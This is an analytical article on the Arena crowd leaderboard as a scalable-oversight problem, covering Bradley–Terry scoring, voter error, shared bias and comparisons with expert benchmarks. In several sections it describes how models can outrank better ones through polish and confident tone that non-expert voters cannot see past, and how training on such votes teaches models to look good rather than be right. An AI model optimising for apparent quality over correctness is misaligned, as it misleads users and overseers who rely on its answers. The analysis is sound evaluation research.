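# Crowd Leaderboards When the Models Know More Than the Voters

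## What is a crowd leaderboard, and why is it an oversight problem?

A crowd leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models that a website computes from its users' votes on pairs of answers. The largest is Arena, which researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, and many people read the list as a guide to which company has the best AI.

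A crowd leaderboard depends on voters being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. That was a fairly safe assumption in 2023, when chatbots made plenty of mistakes that an attentive reader could catch. The strongest models of 2026 write software, legal analysis and scientific explanations that most of their users could not check without a lot of work. AI safety researchers study the general problem of judging a system that is more capable than its judge, which they call scalable oversight. Arena is a practical example of this problem that involves real users and real money.

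### One battle, from prompt to score

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a user wants to know whether she can deduct her home office from her taxes. The site has no preset prompts, so she types the question in her own words. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) defend this choice in *Chatbot Arena*, the project's founding paper, as a way to attract users and collect requests that resemble real use. Two answers appear side by side, and she can vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie", or "both are bad". If she cannot decide, she can keep chatting with the same pair until she prefers one. Once she votes, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for her next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

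The voter gets no marking scheme. In *How It Works*, Arena tells her to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Chiang and colleagues chose this approach because a large and shifting crowd will not apply one set of grading criteria consistently, whereas almost anyone can pick between two answers.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models partway through the conversation, and those votes have counted since 12 May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The battles also introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also built the model used earlier in the chat. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, much as its style control does for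 length and formatting.

To get from votes to scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. Each model gets one number, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the scale that Arena publishes, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

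Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. (Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400, so one of their units is about 174 Arena points.) A computer then searches for the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Early versions of the site used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but the team switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

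In September 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, at 1306. For a 200-point gap, the formula gives Fable a 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, chance of winning. Voters would therefore prefer Granite in roughly one battle out of four, although Fable costs more than 400 times as much to run at the listed prices. The gaps are much narrower at the top of the table. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that three versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the first three places on 22 November, with Carbon at 1528, Argon at 1520 and Neon at 1512. The 16-point gap between first and third gives Carbon a 52% chance of beating Neon.

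Each score is an estimate with a confidence interval. In the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues set out, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share a rank. The prediction formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction. A score therefore doesn't measure whether a model's answers were good in absolute terms.

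### Who votes, and who relies on the result

Anyone may vote on anything. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and they warned that this could bias the results. In its *FAQ*, Arena now describes a broader public of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. It presents this breadth as a virtue, saying that good evaluation should reflect lived experience, "not just expert opinion".

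The crowd has grown rapidly. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because people can also chat on the site without voting. The total includes votes on images, video and web design, so the text ranking uses fewer votes. Some published totals are much lower. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bulletin from the Japanese bank, gave 3.5 million votes in April, close to the figure Arena had announced a year earlier.

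Arena's ranking circulates beyond its own site. MUFG, for example, reprinted it in a bulletin under the heading "Global AI LM Rankings". The bank's readers presumably want to know who is ahead in AI and have no particular interest in how strangers vote on chatbot answers. News coverage also presents the ranking as a measure of who is ahead. When first place on the text leaderboard changed hands twice in autumn 2026, 杨 treated the outcome as a shift in frontier models' performance, though 杨 also noted in the same article that Claude Fable 5.2 still led Arena's separate ranking of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks.

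Laboratories test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often entering several variants of the same model, and users' reactions help them decide which one to release. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena began selling evaluations to laboratories and other businesses in September 2025, and that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. According to Constantin, this income is less secure than subscriptions would be because it depends on how much customers use the service. Arena now gets part of its income from companies whose models it ranks.

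Investors have treated the votes as an asset. In October 2026 Arena announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. When the venture firm Lightspeed invested in 2025, its partner Bucky Moore called the stream of votes an "indispensable ingredient" in how the leading laboratories improve their products, in a statement that LMArena published.

### The voter as a weak judge

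Scalable oversight means methods for supervising or evaluating AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check. "Scalable" refers to the hope that supervision will keep working as the systems become more capable. In ordinary supervision, a person marks the system's output as good or bad, and the developer trains the system to produce more of what the person marked as good. If the person cannot tell good from bad, the marks are wrong in ways that nobody notices, and the training teaches the system to produce work that looks good to that person.

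A crowd leaderboard fits this description quite well. The voter is the weak judge, the two anonymous models are the stronger systems, and the difference between the voter's and the models' ability at the task is the capability gap. One answer tells the user with the tax question that she qualifies for the deduction, and the other tells her that she does not. She asked because she did not know, so she has to vote (or press "tie", or leave) based on how the two answers read. According to 杨, Google aims its Gemini 4 Neon at large software rewrites, checking legal and medical knowledge, and scientific simulation. A typical visitor has even less chance of catching a mistake in these areas.

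Her vote can then be used to train models as well as to adjust their scores. Arena passes some of its users' feedback to developers to help them build better models. In October 2026 it described a method that trained image generators on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit written criteria, and lifted the model FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. This is fairly unproblematic for pictures, because the voter can see most of what she is judging, but she may not be able to tell whether a long answer about drug interactions is correct. If her mistaken vote is used for training, it changes the model itself rather than just its place on a list.

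### Where the comparison is loose

A voter on Arena is in a better position than the weak judge of the textbook problem, for several reasons.

Voters choose their own questions, so a programmer can ask for a function and run it, and a historian can ask about her own period. Many other requests are easy for the voter to judge. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts by subject into some 600 clusters. Poetry, cooking, pet care and database queries were among the larger ones, and no cluster held more than about 1% of the total. But easy prompts may not reveal differences between models. On 30 sample prompts per topic, with another AI model as the judge, GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70b 97% of the time at programming games in Python but only 53% of the time at recommending films.

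The voter also usually knows what she wants. If she needed a two-line email and got an essay, she can judge that the essay is too long at least as well as any expert.

Comparing two answers is easier than grading one. When the answers contradict each other, the voter learns that at least one is wrong, which she couldn't tell from a single confident reply. But she still doesn't know which one to distrust. If both are wrong in the same way, one will still win unless she notices the error and presses "both are bad".

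The most important difference is that Arena averages over a crowd. Individual voters can be quite unreliable without spoiling the ranking, provided their mistakes are random. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 80% of battles against model B, but voters can recognise the better answer in only half of all battles and vote at random in the rest. A's win rate falls to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, and its lead shrinks from about 240 points to about 110. A still ranks above B, and more votes make that order more certain.

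In an early check of Arena's data, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge a sample of battles as experts, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Ordinary users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of the battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. Both groups therefore favored the stronger model, but the users' votes imply a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, compared with 330 to 370 for the experts' votes. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the crowd's extra disagreement with the experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

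Averaging votes does not remove mistakes that voters share. In the example of models A and B, voters might lean towards B in the battles they cannot check, because B writes with more confidence, rather than choosing at random. If half of the battles are uncheckable, B has to win more than 80% of those to overtake A. If three quarters are uncheckable, B needs to win only more than 60% of them. These numbers are invented, but they show that as models improve and voters can check fewer battles, a smaller shared bias can reverse the ranking. Extra votes then make the wrong order look more certain. The experts of 2024 were also re-judging models whose errors a graduate student could find in five minutes, so their result is reassuring about the leaderboard as it was then, but much less reassuring about a contest between two models that both know more than the graduate student.

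### Is preference the target?

A good objection to this view of Arena is that the leaderboard is presented as a measure of what people prefer, and each voter is the authority on their own preferences. LMArena told its users, "You decide." On this view, voters aren't weak judges, because there is no hidden right answer for them to miss, and an expert who disagrees with them just has a different preference. Chiang and colleagues partly support this objection. They classify Arena as a benchmark of human preference, in contrast to benchmarks with an answer key, and argue that for many complex tasks an agreed correct answer is hard to establish or does not exist. Even their two experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 20% of cases, mostly over prompts that had no single right answer.

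The objection seems right for a poem or a birthday message, but it works less well for the tax question. The user is the authority on what she wants, which is to know whether she can claim the deduction, but tax law determines whether an answer is correct. If she votes for the wrong answer because it was clear and friendly, her vote sincerely reports which answer she liked at that moment, and she would take it back once she learned it was wrong. Votes can therefore be good evidence that users liked a model's answers and poor evidence that it is the more capable model. When voters can see what makes an answer good, their votes support both claims. When they can't, the claim about capability needs other evidence.

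Arena makes both claims, depending on the audience. It talks to voters about their needs and standards, and to customers and investors about performance. *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, LMArena's funding announcement of January 2026, says laboratories trust the site as a "gold-standard" for evaluating how models perform in the real world, which could mean either thing. The laboratories' private use of Arena mostly requires the modest claim, since a company choosing between two drafts of a chatbot has good reason to care which one people enjoy using. Using the ranking publicly as a list of the world's best models requires the stronger claim.

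Arena's founders never relied on preference alone. They had experts check the facts in users' battles and offered the experts' agreement with the voters as proof that the votes were of decent quality. That test would make little sense if votes could not be wrong. Arena went further in July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

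## What does a vote measure when the voter cannot check the answer?

Voters who cannot check an answer can still see how long it is, how neatly it is laid out and how confident it sounds. A simple mathematical model separates the quality they can see from the features that merely appeal to them. It shows when these voters will rank two AI models correctly, and when they will get the order wrong however many of them vote.

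### A model of one vote

Give each AI model two numbers. Its quality is how good its answers are by the standard of someone able to check them. Its appeal is everything else about the answers that attracts votes, such as polish, warmth or a confident tone. Suppose that the chance of a voter picking model A over model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = a × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (appeal of A − appeal of B)

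The number a measures how well voters can see quality, and b measures how strongly appeal sways them. When x is zero, each model has a 50% chance of winning the vote, and A's chance rises towards 100% as x grows. If a is zero, voters cannot see quality, and A's chance depends only on appeal.

The terms of x can be regrouped by model:

x = (a × quality of A + b × appeal of A) − (a × quality of B + b × appeal of B)

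The vote now depends only on the difference between two numbers, one for each model, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Given enough votes, Arena's fitted score for each model will therefore approach a × quality + b × appeal, multiplied by about 174 and shifted by the same constant for every model. The formula can fit the votes perfectly even though the score mixes quality with appeal.

As tasks become harder to check, a, the weight that quality carries in votes, falls and the ranking compresses. For three equally appealing models with qualities of 3, 2 and 1, each model leads the next by about 174 points if a is 1. If a drops to 0.25, each lead shrinks to about 43 points, although the models haven't changed. Votes alone can't show whether voters have become worse at seeing quality or the models have become more alike, because a and quality enter the score only as a product. Telling the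 two apart requires ground truth, meaning a trusted answer key or expert verdicts.

The worse model can also rank higher if it is more appealing. This happens when b × (appeal gap) is larger than a × (quality gap). Suppose model A is ahead by 1 in quality, model B is ahead by 0.5 in appeal, and b is 1. B then ranks higher whenever a is below 0.5. Arena's style control removes the part of the appeal term that comes from length and formatting, but appeal from any other source stays in the score.

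### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Model A is better than model B but less polished. On a share d of prompts, voters can see the difference in quality, and they pick A 90% of the time. On all other prompts they go by polish and pick A only 40% of the time. A's overall win rate is

0.9 × d + 0.4 × (1 − d) = 0.4 + 0.5 × d

| Share of prompts on which voters see the difference (d) | A's win rate | A's lead in Arena points |
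|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +382 |
| 0.4 | 60% | +70 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45% | −35 |
| 0 | 40% | −70 |

The better model falls behind once voters can judge fewer than one prompt in five. Even a modest preference for polish can cause this. Here, polish only lowers the better model's chance of winning from 50% to 40% on prompts voters can't judge, but at d = 0.1 those make up nine prompts out of ten.

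Suppose 10,000 people vote when d is 0.1. A wins about 4,500 battles, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 44% to 46%, which is a deficit of 28 to 42 points. Anyone reading the leaderboard would wrongly conclude, with high statistical confidence, that B is the better model. The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, not the error from voters who prefer the worse answer.

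### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

The estimated win rate can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise comes from which voters and prompts happened to turn up, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. At a 45% win rate, the typical error from noise is 5 percentage points with 100 votes, 0.5 points with 10,000 and 0.05 points with a million. Bias is the 45-point gap between the 45% that A gets from these voters and the 90% it would get from voters who could see quality on every prompt, and it stays the same however many votes are collected.

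The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting large crowds in 1785. In his jury theorem, an odd number of people vote independently on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

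The same arithmetic works in reverse for voters who are right less than half the time. In the worked example with d at 0.1, each vote favours the better model, A, only 45% of the time. A leaderboard with 101 votes would still put A ahead about 16% of the time, by luck, but one with 1,001 votes would almost never do so.

Condorcet's theorem also needs the voters' errors to be independent. Voting in private does not ensure this, because people who never meet can still rely on the same evidence and habits of thought (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If a convincing witness has lied, a jury of a thousand is about as likely to believe the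 lie as a jury of twelve.

Arena's voters differ somewhat from this jury because they write their own prompts and see different answers. But every battle between A and B involves the same two models, and a model that sounds confident in one answer will probably sound confident in the next. Once the pair is fixed, it may be fair to treat the votes as independent, but the chance of a correct vote then depends on the pair, and for some pairs it may be below one half. Unlimited votes would put every pair in the order that voters tend to favour, so if voters tend to favour the worse model in two pairs out of ten, only eight pairs would be ordered correctly.

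Arena's data show that its voters' standards shift together, so a bigger crowd would have shown the same shift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who had joined in 2023.

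This drift did little harm to the ranking. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that picked a winner, stayed flat. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both answers if neither meets her standard and otherwise picks the one that seems better. A higher standard applies to both answers, so it mostly cancels out when she compares them, but a preference for polish does not, because one answer is usually more polished. The flat trend is also weak evidence that voters could tell those older models apart, but it is no evidence that they can do so with newer models whose mistakes are harder to see.

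### Careless, unable to tell, or misled

The damage a bad vote does depends on its cause. Careless voters click without reading. If 10% of votes are random in this way, a model that would have won 60% of its battles wins 59%, and its lead falls from 70 points to 63.

A voter who cannot tell which answer is better reads both and picks one at random. Her vote does as much damage as a careless one, but an attention check would not catch her because she was paying attention.

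A misled voter picks the worse answer because it looks better to her. In a large crowd of honest voters, only misled voters can push the better model below 50% of the vote.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, made an early attempt to measure the damage from careless votes. They took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and then replaced some votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st. Random votes should move models in both directions. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so their places depended on few votes. Arena had collected 2 million votes by October 2024 and now has far more, so the same share of random votes should cause less reshuffling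 today among models as far apart as those in the study.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues assigned all the bad votes, 10% of the total, to one chosen model, as a dishonest developer might. Mistral-7b-instruct then rose from 36th to 29th. Honest voters who shared a preference for one model's style would have a similar effect, and collecting more votes from the same crowd would not reduce it.

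A website may be unable to tell careless voters from honest ones by looking for people who disagree with everyone else, because honest voters also disagree about answers to open-ended questions. To test this approach, Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and they rated aspects such as reasoning and writing style separately, but their agreement was still poor. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their best result was 0.27, and five of the twenty results were below zero.

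Misled voters are even harder to find by filtering out unusual votes, because they agree with each other. The filter would keep their votes and might remove the vote of the one person who looked up the answer.

### How many votes settle a comparison?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many votes it takes to establish that people prefer one model to another. Let δ be the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%. The number of decisive votes required is about

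n = 2.63 / δ²

If a model wins 60% of its battles against another, it takes about 263 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. At a 55% win rate, it takes about 1,051. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50%, so halving the margin quadruples the votes. The 16-point lead that separated first from third place on Arena in November 2026 corresponds to a win rate of 52.3% and would take about 5,000 direct votes to detect. Arena can partly make up for a shortage of direct votes because each model's results against other opponents also inform its score.

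Lee examined 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. In six pairs the win rate was within 10 points of even, and a typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes. Lee proved that if the difference between two models is spread thinly across many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the votes does much better than spreading them in proportion. Choosing better prompts can help. Opinions varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a test with 80 fixed questions, than on Arena.

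The formula assumes independent votes, and even a tiny correlation can undermine it. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, n votes carry only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.001, even an unlimited crowd therefore provides less information than 1,000 independent voters, too little to settle a 55% contest. Lee found almost no correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt, but users rarely repeat each other's prompts, so there was little to find. That check would not detect a preference for polish shared by all voters, because such a preference changes the win rate itself.

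The formula also holds when the crowd is wrong. In the worked example with d = 0.1, the worse model wins 55% of battles, so about 1,051 votes are enough to establish its lead.

When two models are nearly tied, a handful of unusual votes can decide which comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest number whose removal would change the leader. They needed to remove only two, in which models ranked 43rd and 45th had beaten one version of GPT-4. Without those losses, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 and took first place. The researchers picked the two votes for their effect, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. On MT-Bench, where experts judged the answers, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes. This fragility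 comes from noise and near-ties, so more votes or better prompts would reduce it.

### Where one score per model fails

The vote model uses a single a and a single b for every voter and every pair of models, although neither is quite constant.

Voters may want different things. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In a second population, opinions are mixed, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce identical results in every head-to-head comparison, and therefore the same leaderboard, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Everyone in the second population would find their favourite model in the top three, but 40% of the first would find their three least favourite models there.

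Differences between groups also appear in Arena's own data. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings for different languages and tasks to about 89,000 decisive votes. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The evidence for strong agreement within language groups is weaker than it looks, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to build it. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, which a list of 52 scores can fit closely by chance. A low rank may also mean that a model writes worse Arabic, rather than that Arabic speakers have different tastes.

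Votes also depend on how closely related the two models are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that a single score per model underestimates how one-sided the votes are between related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive battles, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. That is a lead of about 105 rating points instead of 73. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as one-sided as predicted, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of a model and 1.12 times for other models from the same laboratory. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern.

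A likely explanation is that related models give similar answers, so a voter's reaction to what the answers share cancels out and she decides on the few details that differ. In the vote model, a and b are both larger for such pairs. Similar wording and formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning did. A decisive vote between two versions may still be wrong, since the details that differ might be matters of polish.

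Published scores make a new version of a model look closer to the old one than voters find it, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether the new version is better. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this bias. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 points, and more votes would narrow that margin. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes there were. The bias makes little difference to the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for family resemblance moved no model by more than 8 points. A better formula would not correct for misled voters. If all voters give the same extra weight to polish, one score per model can predict their votes perfectly and still rank the worse model first.

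## Do crowd rankings still separate the strongest models?

Arena's voters still rank strong models far above weak ones. Near the top, scores are much closer together, and some models that differ widely on other tests have almost the same Arena score.

### The standings in late November

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings on a Chinese technology news site, lists these scores for 23–29 November:

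| Model | Text score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It is level in the crowd rankings with Opus 4.6, which is several releases older and already had about 59,000 votes when IT之家 listed it in July.

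Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 are tied, and more votes are unlikely to give either a clear lead. Combining their confidence intervals puts the true difference between 10 points in favour of Opus 4.6 and 8 points in favour of Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 would win between 49% and 51% of their battles. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is statistically significant, since their intervals don't overlap, but Carbon would win only 54% of battles between them.

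A newer model can score lower than an older one. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May, mainly for multi-step reasoning and autonomous coding tasks. It scores 1482, 21 points below Opus 4.6.

Scores at the top of the list used to be more spread out. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 for a dozen models, GPT-4 Turbo beat its closest rival, an earlier version of GPT-4, in 68% of battles, a lead of about 130 points. Carbon leads second-placed Argon by 7 points, which corresponds to a 51% win rate. On 5 December 2025, 43 points separated first place from ninth in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). By early September 2026, the whole top ten fitted within 15 points, according to IT之家. Gemini 4 then widened the gap between first and ninth place to 25 points, so the crowd can still pick out a new leader.

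Crowding explains part of the narrowing. Arena listed 280 text models in December 2025 and 427 in November 2026, and six of the current top ten are versions of Claude. When more closely related models join a list, the gap between first and tenth place shrinks even if voters are as discerning as before.

### Do other tests agree with the crowd?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on this index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. On Arena, however, voters put Argon 18 points above Fable 5.1 and 13 above Opus 5.5.

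No OpenAI model was among Arena's top 15 for text on 22 November. The newest ones might have had too few votes to be listed, but the older ones have been there for a long time, and their order is strange. A version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 ranked 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (High) at 108th and GPT-5 (High) at 113th. Both lower-ranked models came out later and are much stronger at reasoning. A dozen places so far down a crowded list may reflect a gap of only a few points, but voters evidently don't prefer the stronger models' answers.

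A mismatch with a benchmark index doesn't prove that voters are wrong, because there is no single correct way to rank models by capability. Jaeho Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The researchers called Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks third on Arena, an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

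These tests consist of difficult tasks, while Arena's text leaderboard covers whatever people ask a chatbot. A model could be the best at chip design but no better than its rivals at suggesting a birthday present. The two rankings would then disagree without either being wrong.

### The same models when voters can see the result

Arena also runs a leaderboard for front-end development, where users compare web pages built by models. Voters can click a button and see whether it works. Several models appear on both lists, so the gaps between them can be compared directly. The table shows Claude Fable 5.2's lead over four of them in IT之家's figures for 23–29 November, and the win rate each lead implies.

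| Fable 5.2 against | Text | Front-end |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +14 (52%) | +164 (72%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +18 (53%) | +151 (70%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | +19 (53%) | +139 (69%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | −25 (46%) | +53 (58%) |

IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across Arena's leaderboards, and a score of 1800 does mean different things on different leaderboards. But the gap between two models' scores on one leaderboard converts into a win rate, and win rates are comparable across leaderboards. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5.2 ran at a slightly different effort setting on each leaderboard, and people who ask for web pages are probably more technical than the average visitor.

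Even so, voters who can barely tell Fable 5.2 from Kimi K3 in conversation prefer Fable 5.2's web pages almost three times out of four. One reason may be that a broken page is easy to notice. Another may be that building a page is harder than answering a typical question, so the models differ more in how well they do it. The votes don't show how much each reason contributes. They also don't show that the winning page is better in every way, since voters can miss a security hole in a page just as they can miss a false claim in an essay.

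A second comparison comes from *AA-3D*, in which models respond to 55 fixed prompts by writing code for interactive 3D scenes that run in a web browser. Raters choose between two scenes without knowing which model made each. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 was 67 Elo points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 69 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 November, which implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with either model. Its confidence interval, 1,246 to 1,297, did not overlap with either of theirs.

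This result is weaker evidence for the crowd than it first appears. EconoTimes describes the raters only as "reviewers", so they might be graphic artists, paid crowd workers or the testing company's staff. The test also separated only the leader from the other models. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were two points apart, and when the test launched in October, Sonnet 5.5 was statistically level with three other models. Visible output doesn't guarantee a clear winner on Arena either, where front-end voters have Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 two points apart.

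Creative writing falls in between, because readers can judge a story without looking anything up but differ in taste. Fable 5.2 leads Arena's creative-writing ranking with a score of 1525, 27 points ahead of Opus 4.6, although the two are tied on text overall. Fable 5.2 is new, and its creative-writing score uses only some of its roughly 5,800 votes, so it is less precise than the overall score. If the lead is real, the overall tie means Fable 5.2 does no better than Opus 4.6, or slightly worse, on other prompts.

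### Expert users and harder prompts

In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost equal on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but on expert prompts Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440. The 105-point gap implies that Opus 4.5 would win about 65% of expert battles against Grok 4.1, compared with 49% of general ones.

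LMArena picked this pair to illustrate the point, and Opus 4.5's 85-point gain was the largest of any model. The median "thinking" model, which works through a problem before it answers, gained only 15 points, and the median model without this step lost 9. Still, the direction of the changes suggests that they reflect ability. OpenAI's reasoning models and the GPT-5 family gained 14 to 35 points, while the versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 and ChatGPT-4o lost 18. Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, lost 33 to 70.

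But Arena Expert changes both the prompts and the voters. Experts ask harder questions, which may reveal differences that don't show up on easy ones. They also know more about the answers and may catch errors that other users would miss. Either change alone could widen the gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

To separate the effect of harder prompts from the effect of expert knowledge, Arena would have to show the same pairs of answers to experts and ordinary users. If ordinary users also preferred Opus 4.5 in 65% of the expert battles, the harder prompts would explain the result, but if they split evenly, the experts' knowledge would explain it. Having experts judge the general prompts would also help, since they might find differences that the original voters overlooked.

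Expert votes aren't checked against an answer key either. An expert in a hurry may reward an answer that sounds like her colleagues, and a question at the edge of her field may be as hard for her to check as a tax question is for a layperson. Arena Expert therefore shows that the ranking depends heavily on who asks and what they ask, but it doesn't prove that the expert ranking is correct.

### Graders who know what good work looks like

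In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used a slower method. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to human work. They argue that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. In the October 2026 round of 11 tasks and six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

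*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round. The graders thus found a 17-point gap between two models that were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. The gap supports the view that people can still tell strong models apart, provided they have done the job themselves and take time over the grading.

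Arena's voters rate Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 equally, at 1502. If the two rounds of Epoch's test were similarly difficult, the newer model improved by 17 points on research work, but its Arena score did not rise.

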